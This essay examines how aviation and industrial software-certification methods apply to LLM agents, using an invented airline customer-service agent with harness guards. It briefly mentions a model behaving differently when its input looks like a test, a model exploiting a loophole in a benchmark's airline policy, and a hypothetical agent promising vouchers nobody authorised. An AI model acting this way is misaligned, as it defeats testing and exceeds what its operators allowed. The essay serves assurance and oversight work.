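# Which assurance methods from certified software still work on LLM agents

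## What software certification relies on, and what an LLM agent changes

Certified software is software that a public authority has accepted for a use where failure could injure or kill people, such as in aircraft, trains and medical devices. To get that acceptance, the developer provides evidence of how engineers built and checked the software. An LLM agent combines a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text, with ordinary code that lets the model act, for example by changing a flight booking or paying out money. The methods already used for certified software are a natural place to start when seeking assurance about such agents. Whether those methods carry over depends on why they work for ordinary software, and the standards give few reasons for that.

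In aviation, the main software standard is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. The American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed it in 2011 as part of a series that began in 1982. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats it as an acceptable way, though not the only one, to show that airborne software meets the regulations. The FAA approves software only for a specific product.

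A project under DO-178C starts with a plan for showing compliance, which the developer agrees with the certification authority. Systems engineers hand over the requirements assigned to software, and the developer refines these into high-level requirements. For all but the least critical software, the developer then produces a software architecture and low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. Programmers write the source code and compile it into the executable that runs on the aircraft's computer. Reviewers compare each product with the one before it, testers run the executable against its requirements, and the records go to the authority. DO-178C fixes the objectives but lets the developer propose the activities for meeting them.

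Software certification relies largely on five practices. An assurance level, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic down to E for software with no effect on safety, sets how much verification the software must undergo. The number of objectives rises from 26 at level D to 71 at level A. Trace links connect each requirement to its design, code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Structural coverage measures how much of the program the tests have exercised, and higher levels require finer measures, up to modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at level A. Independent verification means that someone other than the author checks the work. Formal proof shows mathematically that a property holds for every possible input.

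### The argument behind the standard

DO-178C lists what a developer must show but mostly doesn't explain why showing it should make anyone believe the software is safe. Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the missing argument in *Explicate ’78*, working at NASA's Langley Research Center with FAA sponsorship. They wrote it as an assurance case, an explicit argument from evidence to a claim, and kept as close as they could to the standard's wording.

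The top-level claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. At level D, this claim rests on the premises that the high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements and that the executable properly refines the high-level requirements. Together, these premises mean that the software is correct, which Holloway and Graydon carefully distinguish from being safe. Correctness supports the safety claim only because DO-178C assumes that a separate safety assessment, outside the software project, puts everything necessary for safety into the requirements and sets the assurance level.

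Alongside this main argument is a second one, about confidence in the evidence of correctness. At level D, it rests on five processes: planning, checking the verification itself, configuration management (control over which version is which), quality assurance, and liaison with the authority. Most of what the higher levels add belongs to this second argument, including every objective added between level B and level A. The claim of correctness is therefore the same for level A, the most critical software on an airliner, as for level B, but there is more reason to believe it.

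These premises provide assurance through a rigorous process and evidence of correctness, and none of them is a measured failure rate. Holloway and Graydon refused to quantify the strength of the argument because they would have had to guess how effective each objective is.

In many places, neither DO-178C nor its companion document explains why meeting a given set of objectives is enough, so the corresponding step in the reconstruction is only an assertion. The committee that wrote the standard broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed on little about why. An engineer with a new kind of product therefore can't look up an objective's purpose to check whether it still applies, and someone has to work that purpose out first.

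Some of what the argument needs is plain in the reconstruction. Some of it is so ordinary for conventional code that few people would think to write it down. Five assumptions matter most for agents:

- Requirements exist before the code, and people outside the software project answer for their quality. Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would serve badly any community whose developers write their own requirements, because a project can follow it faithfully and implement a bad requirement correctly.
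- Every part of the code is there for a stated reason. Trace links can show this only because an engineer can read a line and explain what it is for.
- Behaviour repeats. A test record describes a past run, and it is evidence about next year's flights only if the same input leads to the same result.
- The approved version stays fixed. From level D upwards, developers label every version and control which one goes aboard. They even control the compiler, since a different version might produce slightly different code from the same source.
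- The product does not react to testing. In ordinary software, code that detected a test bench would be code without a requirement, and a reviewer could find it, whereas a language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, with no such line for a reviewer to find.

### Model, harness and one tool call

An agent consists of a model and a harness, and the assumptions fail only in the model. Willison (2026), in *How I think about Codex*, quotes the formula "Model + Harness = the Agent" from Gabriel Chua, an engineer at OpenAI. The harness is the program code around the model, which builds the model's input, reads its output and runs the tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the same division and adds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the two working together. For assurance, it is useful to consider them separately, because the harness is ordinary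 software that someone wrote line by line for reasons they could state, while the model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusted and no programmer chose.

As an invented example, an airline's customer service agent has four sub-agents. A triage agent reads the customer's message and hands the conversation to a question-answering agent, a seat-booking agent or a refund agent. Each of those three has a single tool, which looks up answers, changes seats or pays refunds of up to 300 euros per booking, respectively. This design adds the refund agent to a public example for the Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents. AgentOps' *Airline Customer Service Agent* reproduces the original code, with its triage, question-answering and seat-booking agents. VentureBeat's *OpenAI open sourced a new Customer Service Agent framework* describes a larger airline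 demonstration from OpenAI, and the version that OpenAI now documents includes an agent for refunds and compensation.

In the public code, the seat-booking agent has English instructions to ask for a confirmation number and then for the desired seat. The seat tool is a few lines of Python that accept any confirmation number and any seat, and check only that a flight number exists. Nothing in the code makes the agent ask the right questions, so that depends on the model.

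Suppose a customer of the invented airline writes that she paid 120 euros for extra legroom and didn't get it. The triage agent hands her to the refund agent. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides what happens next, a tool call, into five steps:

1. The harness sends the model the conversation, the refund agent's instructions and a description of the refund tool, with its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
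2. The model returns a tool call. This is a piece of structured text that names the refund tool and gives an amount of 120 euros.
3. The harness reads that text and runs the refund function.
4. The harness sends the model the earlier material again, now with the function's result.
5. The model writes a reply to the customer, or returns another tool call.

OpenAI's *Running agents* describes these steps as part of a loop. A handover works similarly, with the harness switching to another sub-agent when the model's output names one. The harness can also pause the loop until a human approves an action.

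The model produces only text, and no money moves until the harness runs the function. The natural place for a guard is therefore just before the function runs. A guard is a piece of harness code that allows or refuses a tool call by a fixed rule. Developers also have some choice over what to leave to the model and what to handle in the harness. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. Its example is a refund function that takes no order number because the code supplies it. If the airline's harness takes the booking number from the customer's login, the model cannot specify someone else's booking.

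### Where the variation comes from

A common objection to certifying LLM agents is their nondeterminism, meaning that the same input can give different outputs on different runs. The term covers at least four separate problems, which have different remedies.

The best-known source of variation is sampling. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the serving software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which in theory removes this variation.

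In practice, outputs still vary at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces this to changes in batch size. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch depends on how busy the server is. The low-level routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, and rounding can make the order affect the result. For example, in computer arithmetic (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Such differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. The article rejects most of the usual explanation, which is that graphics processors do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order, because running the same matrix multiplication on the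 same data a thousand times gives exactly the same result each time.

Thinking Machines sent Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When Thinking Machines used replacement routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

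The split over Feynman's birthplace is harmless because both answers are right, but a near-tie between paying a refund and asking for a receipt might matter to the airline. Still, the result is encouraging because it shows that engineering can remove variation between identical requests, a supposedly inherent property of language models, with some loss of speed. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the repeatable version, which Thinking Machines had not tried hard to optimise. The airline would have to keep the processor and software version fixed, a condition avionics engineers will recognise, because changing either may still change the result.

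Certifying an LLM agent would also require holding the model fixed, which a customer of a hosted model often can't do. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts ordinary software dependencies, where a developer receives a numbered version and chooses whether to adopt it, with hosted models, which a provider may change without changing the name. It cites measurements from 2023 in which the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, with no change of version. This measure is strict, since a change in formatting alone can stop code from running, but the same change would also break a harness written for the old format.

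More recent monitoring gives an idea of how common such changes are. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 endpoints (the network addresses customers use to reach hosted models) every hour for more than four months, looking for shifts in the probabilities the models gave to a single token. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. These were inferred from statistics rather than disclosed by the providers, and some may have been trivial for users. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so a customer might expect the hosted copy to stay the same.

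The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, can change as well. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) counts three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok. The paper also offers a cheap way to detect changes, which is to find inputs on which even a tiny change to the model visibly alters the output, and then repeat them. The method needs only the output text, and the researchers ran it on 131 endpoints. With it, an airline can learn that the approved version has gone, but cannot bring it back. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes automatic gates that block an update until it passes the deployer's own tests, which is close to configuration management in aviation. Such a gate requires an old version to fall back on, which an airline has if it runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

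The last source is the world outside the model. Seats sell out, the airline changes its baggage policy, and customers phrase things in new ways. An autopilot also faces different conditions on every flight, but an agent's own earlier outputs become part of its later inputs. As Anthropic points out, agents change the state of their environment and adapt as they go, so mistakes can propagate and compound. If the seat-booking agent asks an odd question in the second message of one run but not another, the customer gives an odd answer in the third, and the two runs stay different from then on.

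### Would a repeatable agent be enough?

Suppose the airline hosts the model itself, freezes the weights and the software, sets the temperature to zero and uses slower, deterministic routines. The same input now gives the same output every time, so engineers can replay a failure exactly, and a test that passed once will pass again. But nondeterminism isn't the main obstacle to certification, so the airline still has much of the work left to do.

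Repeatable test results aren't enough, because customers hardly ever send the same input twice. If a tester shows that the agent refuses a refund to a man who missed his flight, that doesn't establish what it will do for a woman who missed hers and mentions a sick child, or for the same man writing in Portuguese. With ordinary code, an engineer could find out by reading the program. If a single comparison decides the case, a few tests on either side of it settle all the others. Nobody can reliably identify such a comparison in an LLM's weights, so a repeatable result for one message doesn't establish how the agent will handle other messages.

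The lack of a specification is at least as serious a problem. Certification compares behaviour with requirements written beforehand, and nobody has written requirements for much of what an agent does. Anthropic observes that two engineers can read the same initial specification and disagree about how the AI should handle edge cases, and that teams who put off writing tests end up "reverse-engineering success criteria from a live system". In its example, a flight-booking task from the benchmark τ2-bench, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed by the written criteria, but Anthropic judged that it had found a better solution for the customer. An airline might well disagree. Making the model repeatable would ensure that the agent used the same loophole every time, but it would not settle who is right.

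The refund limit is the reverse case, because the airline can state the requirement before anyone writes code. Total refunds on a booking must not exceed 300 euros. A guard in the harness adds the requested amount to what has already been refunded on the booking and refuses the call if the sum is over the limit. An engineer can read that comparison, link it to the requirement and test it on both sides of the limit. The guard enforces the limit even if the model requests a different amount on every run. It cannot determine whether the customer with the missing legroom should get her 120 euros, and making the model repeatable would not give the airline a rule for that either.

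## Setting how much assurance an agent needs

Checking software costs money, so the airline must decide how much checking each part of its agent needs. Certified industries decide this before anyone writes the software, by asking what would happen if it failed. That question doesn't depend on how the software works inside, so it should carry over to an agent fairly well. But the answer may require checks that nobody can perform on a neural network.

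### From a failure to a level

Aviation engineers first list a system's functions, such as managing fuel or holding a course, then ask how each could fail and what the worst credible failure would do to the aircraft and the people in it. The severity of that outcome determines the assurance level. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, notes that a function that works wrongly or does something unintended is often more serious than one that stops working. DASA, Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority, bases the level on the worst credible failure, so a fault that usually does little harm can still put software at level A.

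The severity classes below come from the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on the safety of airliner systems. The last two columns give the number of DO-178C objectives at each level and how many require a check by someone other than the author.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest allowed frequency per flight hour | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 30 |
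| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: physical distress, possibly injuries, or a significant loss of safety margin | about 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: some discomfort, or slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety: inconvenience at most | no limit | 0 | 0 |

The largest step in the table is from level D to level C, where the objectives begin to cover the low-level requirements and the source code. A language model will cause difficulty at this step.

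Factories and process plants use a similar scale from IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and programmable safety systems. It grades a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, by safety integrity level (SIL), with SIL 4 the most demanding. A function that operates only rarely has a target for the probability of failing when called on. One that operates often or all the time has a target for dangerous failures per hour. itemis, a software company, lists the bands:

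| Level | Probability of failure when called on | Failures per hour in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

### Why a level prescribes work and not a failure rate

No authority certifies that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. The aviation frequencies in these tables apply to a failure condition of the aircraft, whatever its cause. Rushby shows how the strictest one could have been derived. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and none of those 100 conditions should occur in the life of the fleet, then each must occur less often than about once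 in a billion hours.

According to itemis, the IEC 61508 bands apply to random hardware failures. An engineer can estimate how often a valve will wear out by looking at other valves of the same make. A programming mistake instead causes a failure whenever the inputs reach it, and an engineer can learn little about how often that will happen from mistakes in other programs.

Engineers could once test everything in a simple system. The FAA accepts that this is impossible or impractical for complex systems, and lets developers rely on a disciplined development process instead. The more severe the effects of a failure, the more rigorous the process must be. EASA, the European aviation regulator, took the same view when Airbus objected to treating assurance levels as safety objectives. EASA replied that, for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" becomes a level of confidence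 in the development process, such as level A.

The failure conditions have tolerable rates, but the software objectives are all about correctness, and the higher levels just have more of them. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it isn't clear why more evidence of correctness would mean fewer failures.

Holloway and Graydon found that most of the extra assurance work adds confidence. Holloway observes in *Making the Implicit Explicit* that software can meet all its requirements even if its tests skip some statements, but an engineer whose tests run every statement has better reason to believe that it does.

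To get from confidence to a rate, Rushby uses an idea that he credits to Littlewood and others. Call software perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Perfect software does what its requirements should have been, so a program that correctly implements a bad requirement doesn't qualify. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an engineer can hold a degree of belief that it is, and more verification can raise that belief. The chance of a failure is then:

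chance of failure = chance that the software is imperfect × chance that imperfect software fails

If engineers put the chance of imperfection at 1 in 100, and think an imperfect version would fail once in 10,000 uses, multiplying the two gives a one-in-a-million chance of failure on any given use. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to defend, but the calculation shows that work that lowers the chance of imperfection also lowers the expected failure rate, even if it doesn't measure that rate.

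### What breaks when the software is a model

With a language model, the first factor is 1. Once the refund agent has made a single mistake in testing, it can't be perfect, and its chance of failure is its error rate. Better training may lower that rate, but the developer has to measure the improvement and can't infer it from how much work went in. Measurement alone can't show that the agent meets the rates in the upper rows of the tables, because that would take far too many test runs.

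A high assurance level also requires tasks that may have no equivalent for a neural network. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that static analysis (checking code without running it), formal verification and comprehensive testing do not transfer to machine-learning models. She reasons that these techniques depend on engineers being able to determine what a system does from its design, but a model's design determines only how it learns. Researchers have since developed more ways to verify neural networks, so her conclusion about formal methods may now be too broad, but her reasoning still applies to the source code objectives of DO-178C.

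The standards offer little help on what to do instead. IEC 61508-3, the software part of IEC 61508, has tables that recommend or discourage techniques at each level. In the 2010 edition, the entry for artificial intelligence covers only its use to correct faults while a system is running. The table makes no recommendation about this use at SIL 1 and recommends against it from SIL 2 to SIL 4, where a developer who still chooses it has to justify the choice to the assessor. The entry doesn't settle whether a model may carry out a safety function itself, though people sometimes read it as a ban on AI in safety software.

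ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for developing one, and ordinary safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. The refund agent and its guard fit the third case. But TR 5469 is guidance, as the certification company Nemko Digital points out, so it sets no requirements for SIL 2 or SIL 3. The first part of its planned successor, TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. ISO/IEC registered that part as a project in May 2024. In April 2026, it closed the comment period on a committee draft of the third part, which gives examples.

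An earlier problem arises at the method's first step, listing the system's functions. Engineers can complete that list for an aircraft's fuel system, but not for a general-purpose agent. Suppose the airline built its question-answering agent to explain baggage fees and check-in times, and a customer asks whether she can pack spare lithium batteries in her suitcase. They belong in the cabin, where the crew can deal with a fire, but nothing prevents the model from telling her that the suitcase is fine. If the airline didn't list advice on dangerous goods as a function, it won't have assessed what happens when that advice is wrong.

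Khlaaf's remedy is to define the conditions under which the system is meant to operate, as developers of self-driving cars do when they approve a car for motorways in clear weather but not for city streets in snow. She asks for a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model, and compares this with aviation, where the authority approves a particular aircraft design, not a generic vehicle. The airline has to enforce an agent's limits as well as write them down, because customers will not have read them. For instance, harness code can recognise questions about dangerous goods and reply with a fixed text. The code will miss some of these questions, so the severity of a wrong answer still matters.

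### Grading the use or grading the model

Assurance levels and SILs are consequence tiers, in that they grade a particular use by the harm it could do. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely on capability thresholds, which grade a model by what it is able to do. Each company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon or greatly speeding up AI research, and calls for stronger safeguards when a model has them. (AI Assurance Levels, despite the name, grade how thorough an audit is.)

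A good argument for capability thresholds is that no one has a complete list of the functions a model will perform. A developer that sells a model to thousands of companies cannot foresee everything they will do with it, and a thief who copies the weights won't keep to a list of approved uses. Every copy of the model has the same dangerous abilities, so it makes sense to look for those abilities directly, before the model has any customers.

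But a capability threshold is almost useless to the airline. A model can be below every threshold and still mishandle a hundred refunds a day. Its grade also stays the same whether the harness lets it read the baggage rules or move money. A more capable model might even be safer for refunds, if it makes fewer mistakes. Consequence tiers miss the risk of many companies failing together, because each company grades only its own use. When a provider changes a model that thousands of companies depend on, a flaw can reach all of them at once, and none of them would have counted that as one event in its own assessment.

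The two also differ in timing. Aviation engineers set the level from the planned function, before the software exists. A capability threshold normally requires testing a finished model, by which time the safeguards should already be in place. Anthropic's policy avoids this problem for one threshold, on AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected. On 10 November 2026, in the amended S-1 filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. It based the judgement on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from its current models. This is closer to how aviation works and probably wise when progress is this fast, but it makes the grade harder to check because outsiders can't test a forecast as they can a model.

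Deciding how thoroughly to verify an agent has to start with the consequence tier. The developer's threshold may still help the airline decide which model not to connect to its systems.

### Severity and control together

Severity alone treats a model that advises a clerk the same as one that pays out money by itself. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard of 2012, avoids this by also asking how much control the software has. Khlaaf recommends the standard as a basis for assessing AI because it deals with whole systems, including behaviour that emerges from the interaction of their parts. It has five software control categories, which in simplified form are:

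- Autonomous: the software controls something hazardous, and nothing else could detect a fault and intervene in time.
- Semi-autonomous: the software is in control, but an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene.
- Redundant fault-tolerant: the software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, and independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition.
- Influential: the software supplies information that people use in making decisions.
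- No safety impact.

The standard combines these with four severity classes to give a criticality index from 1, the most critical, to 5. The severity classes cover financial loss as well as death, injury and environmental damage, so they are easier to apply to an airline's service desk than the aviation scale is.

| Control category | Catastrophic ($10 million or more) | Critical ($1 million to $10 million) | Marginal ($100,000 to $1 million) | Negligible (under $100,000) |
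|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines what assurance work the developer does. At index 4, the developer carries out safety-specific testing. At index 3, the developer tests more thoroughly and also analyzes the requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the detailed design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code. This order suits language models because the tasks that nobody can do properly on a neural network only appear at indexes 1 and 2. A developer can therefore aim for a design in which the model is never at index 1 or 2 and the harness handles the more critical functions.

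Several recent frameworks apply the same idea to LLMs. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) grades uses of LLMs in engineering work by autonomy and impact. Autonomy runs from "assisted", where the model only improves what a person has written, to "fully automated", where nobody checks the output. Impact is low, medium or high. A tool that suggests better wording for requirements, with an engineer approving each change, is rated low risk. A tool that tells people without legal training whether a law applies to them is rated high risk, because its users can't tell when it is wrong. Otten and colleagues conclude that risk comes from the use, not the model. They have yet to validate the framework, and a relevant gap is that their grid leaves out exposure, which car makers use to measure how often a dangerous situation arises. For LLMs, Otten and colleagues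 interpret exposure as the scale on which people use the model.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable model ask permission before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. This is encouraging for the airline, which can't change the model much but can decide how much the model does alone.

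The scale can mislead, though, when the user is a customer. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in a refund conversation is the person who wants the money. If the refund agent asks her to approve a payment of 120 euros to herself, the scale rates the agent's autonomy as low, but the airline has no protection. The airline's losses depend on whether someone on its side can intervene, which is closer to what the military categories measure.

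The most detailed of these schemes, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), is less convincing. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as autonomy, reversibility and data sensitivity. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, so many harmless features can't offset one dangerous feature. This principle is sound, and aviation treats the worst credible failure the same way. However, the scores in the worked examples don't follow the scoring table. The table gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions and a 3 for harm that could be public-facing. The sample transaction agent, which makes purchases and payments, gets a 1 on both and ends up in the middle tier.

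If the airline applied the table as written, its refund agent would be in the top tier. Its question-answering agent probably would be too, since it also deals with the public. None of the seven sample agents falls in the lowest tier, not even a tool that suggests code for a programmer to accept or ignore. A scale that puts nearly everything near the top does little to help decide where to spend the checking budget. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that different assessors may reach different results.

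### A level for the airline agent

On aviation's scale, the refund agent would be at level E, which has no objectives. The FAA puts passenger inconvenience under "no safety effect", and the scale doesn't count money or unfair treatment. DO-178C wouldn't apply to a customer service system anyway. The airline can keep the method but use a different scale, such as the monetary loss bands in MIL-STD-882E.

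One wrong refund costs the airline at most 300 euros, which is negligible. But if the agent makes 10,000 refund decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, it makes 100 wrong decisions a day. If all of those were full payments to people who weren't entitled to them, the airline would lose 30,000 euros a day. The real loss would be smaller, since some errors would be refusals and many claims are for less than the limit. Wrong refusals also harm customers, and the airline's losses don't include that harm.

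It is more reasonable for the airline to count these errors as one failure than as a hundred small ones, because they have one cause and will continue until someone notices. A clerk who misunderstands a rule affects only the customers that clerk serves, but an agent that misunderstands it, perhaps after a change to the model, repeats the error in every conversation that touches on the rule. At roughly one dollar to the euro, the loss passes $100,000 on the fourth day, which makes it marginal, and $1 million after nearly five weeks, which makes it critical. An airline with the same agent but only 100 refund decisions a day would take about eleven months to lose the first $100,000. Volume and time to detection can therefore change the level even if the software stays the same.

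Without a guard or any review, the refund agent has autonomous control, and its losses have no clear limit because the tool would pay whatever amount the model wrote. That gives an index of 1, which would require analyzing code that the model doesn't have. With the guard, and with staff who check a sample of refunds every day and can switch the agent off, its control is semi-autonomous. The index is then 4 if the staff can be relied on to catch a systematic error within three days, and 3 if they might take a month. A language model can meet the requirements for either. If the staff might take two months, the index is 2, and the airline would again need an analysis that nobody can do.

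DO-178C has a rule for this arrangement, called safety monitoring. If a monitor protects against a function's dangerous failures, the function's own software can drop to the level required for loss of the function. The monitor must then meet the higher level, detect those failures, and keep working after any fault that disables the function. The airline would therefore treat the guard as the most critical software in the agent, at index 1. This is practical because the guard is only a few lines long and engineers can analyse all of it. They may even believe that it is perfect, in Rushby's sense, though nobody could believe that of the model.

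The monitor justifies this reduction only for the failures it covers, and the 300-euro guard doesn't cover a wrong refund of 120 euros. Adding a limit on total refunds per day might not work well, because normal refunds are already large and vary from day to day. If half of the 10,000 decisions properly end in a refund averaging 100 euros, the airline pays out 500,000 euros on an ordinary day, and an extra 30,000 euros could easily be mistaken for the effect of bad weather. A better guard would check each claim against the airline's records. For the customer who paid 120 euros for extra legroom, harness code could confirm that she bought the seat, that she ended up in another one, and that the refund doesn't exceed what she paid. This leaves fewer decisions to the model, and each such rule reduces the loss that the daily checks have to catch.

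The airline could instead have a clerk approve every refund, which might move the agent down to the redundant fault-tolerant category. The FAA lets an applicant count on human action in a safety analysis only if people will notice the warning and have a reasonable chance of acting correctly in time, without an excessive workload. At one minute per refund, 10,000 decisions would keep about 21 clerks busy for an eight-hour shift, and a clerk who has approved 400 good refunds in a row may not look closely at the next one. Sending clerks only the refunds that the records can't confirm would be more realistic.

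The other sub-agents need their own grades. A wrong handover by the triage agent mostly wastes time. The seat-booking agent could offer a child a seat in an emergency exit row, where the airline needs an adult who can open the door. Cabin crew would normally spot this before take-off, but a guard that refuses exit rows takes little work to add. The question-answering agent has the most severe credible failure of the four, because it could give wrong advice about lithium batteries. It would get the lightest grade if only financial losses counted, since it cannot spend money.

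## Tracing requirements to behaviour and tests

Once the airline has decided how much assurance each sub-agent needs, it has to write down what each one must do and show that it does so. Certified projects organise this work with trace links from each requirement to its code and tests, and from each piece of code back to a requirement.

Tracing in each direction finds different mistakes. If a requirement leads to no code, the developers forgot to build something, and if it leads to no test, nobody has checked it. If a piece of code leads back to no requirement, the software has a function that nobody asked for. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, points out that extraneous code counts against the developer under DO-178C even if it works correctly. This is reasonable because the safety assessment considered only the functions on its list.

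Tracing works in both directions for the harness. Suppose an engineer reviewing the 300-euro guard finds a line that lets one email address exceed the limit. The engineer looks for the requirement behind it, finds none and removes the line.

### Where the links break

Nobody can trace requirements through the model in the same way. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025), by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, lists traceability among the main obstacles to certification because people can't interpret the weights of a deep neural network. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from the SAE International and EUROCAE committee drafting an aviation standard for machine learning, describes the low-level design that training produces as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

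Each training step slightly adjusts a huge number of weights to improve the model's output on a batch of examples. Training doesn't reserve particular weights for a particular rule, so the weights that help a refund agent ask for a booking code may also help it with Portuguese grammar.

Forward tracing still partly works, since the airline can link a requirement to a test and see whether the agent passes. Backward tracing needs a list of parts with a reason for each, and the model has no such list. Suppose the refund agent starts promising vouchers to customers who are upset. No requirement mentions vouchers, but there is also no section of program code for them that a reviewer could find, so the airline learns about the promises only when a tester or a customer comes across one. Structural coverage, the other way to search for unintended code, has the same problem.

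Requirements written in prose are also hard to trace in an agent. In an ordinary project, a programmer reads "check the customer's identity", decides what it means and writes code that a reviewer can compare with the sentence. In an agent, the sentence goes into the prompt and the model interprets it again in every conversation, so the reviewer has no fixed interpretation to check. The model might accept a name and date of birth from one customer and require a passcode from the next.

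### Could attribution or interpretability supply the missing link?

Researchers use training-data attribution to try to identify the training examples that most affected a given output. The most direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Retraining a large model this way takes far too much computation, so researchers estimate the effect from how the example would have shifted the weights. With a good enough method, an auditor could trace a refund paid without an identity check to the texts that made the model likely to pay it.

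For large models, these estimates are approximate, and the influence on an output may be spread over many training examples. An airline that uses a hosted model has neither the weights nor the training data, so it would depend on the provider to do the analysis. Even a perfect analysis would only trace the output to training texts, most of which don't correspond to any requirement.

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes while processing an input. They search for patterns that correspond to a concept, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the output changes. Suppose that suppressing a pattern for "unverified customer" made the refund agent pay without a check. This would be good evidence that the pattern matters, but it wouldn't show that the pattern implements the whole rule, or that no other mechanism can lead to a payment. Backward traceability requires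 explaining everything in the model, and current methods explain only parts of it.

Simpler ways of inspecting a model's internals are less reliable. Attention scores, for example, measure how much the model's processing of one word draws on another. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) cautions against reading individual scores directly, because the model combines many of them across its layers.

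EASA's guidance allows for this uncertainty. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers must explain a model well enough for engineers to justify its behaviour and for users to interpret its output. Where full insight into the model isn't possible, EASA expects extra safety measures. Interpretability may well help the airline's provider diagnose a failure, but it can't yet supply the missing trace links.

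### Data in place of low-level requirements

Aviation is moving the lower trace links from the finished program to the data and the training process. EASA's approach, called learning assurance, covers the planned work needed to be adequately confident that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the trained component meets its requirements and handles inputs it hasn't seen. Developers set quality requirements for the training, validation and test data and check the data against them. They also document the whole process so they can trace each version of the model to a known dataset and training run.

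*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, NASA, 2024) explains this role for data by treating the data as instances of the requirements on the model's behaviour. For example, a high-level requirement might say that a component must recognise a runway. Nobody can write the low-level requirements as rules about pixels, so engineers collect photographs and label the runway in each one. The usual standards for requirements then apply to the data, so a dataset without any night landings is incomplete in much the same way as a specification that omits them.

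Agogino and colleagues also describe a two-way check. Each requirement on the component must refer to at least one parameter of its operating conditions, such as visibility, and every parameter must appear in at least one requirement. This restores some traceability between the requirements and the operating conditions. But they acknowledge that for functions such as perception, developers can't readily trace general requirements to data in the conventional way, or rely on tracing the implementation back to its requirements as they would for ordinary software.

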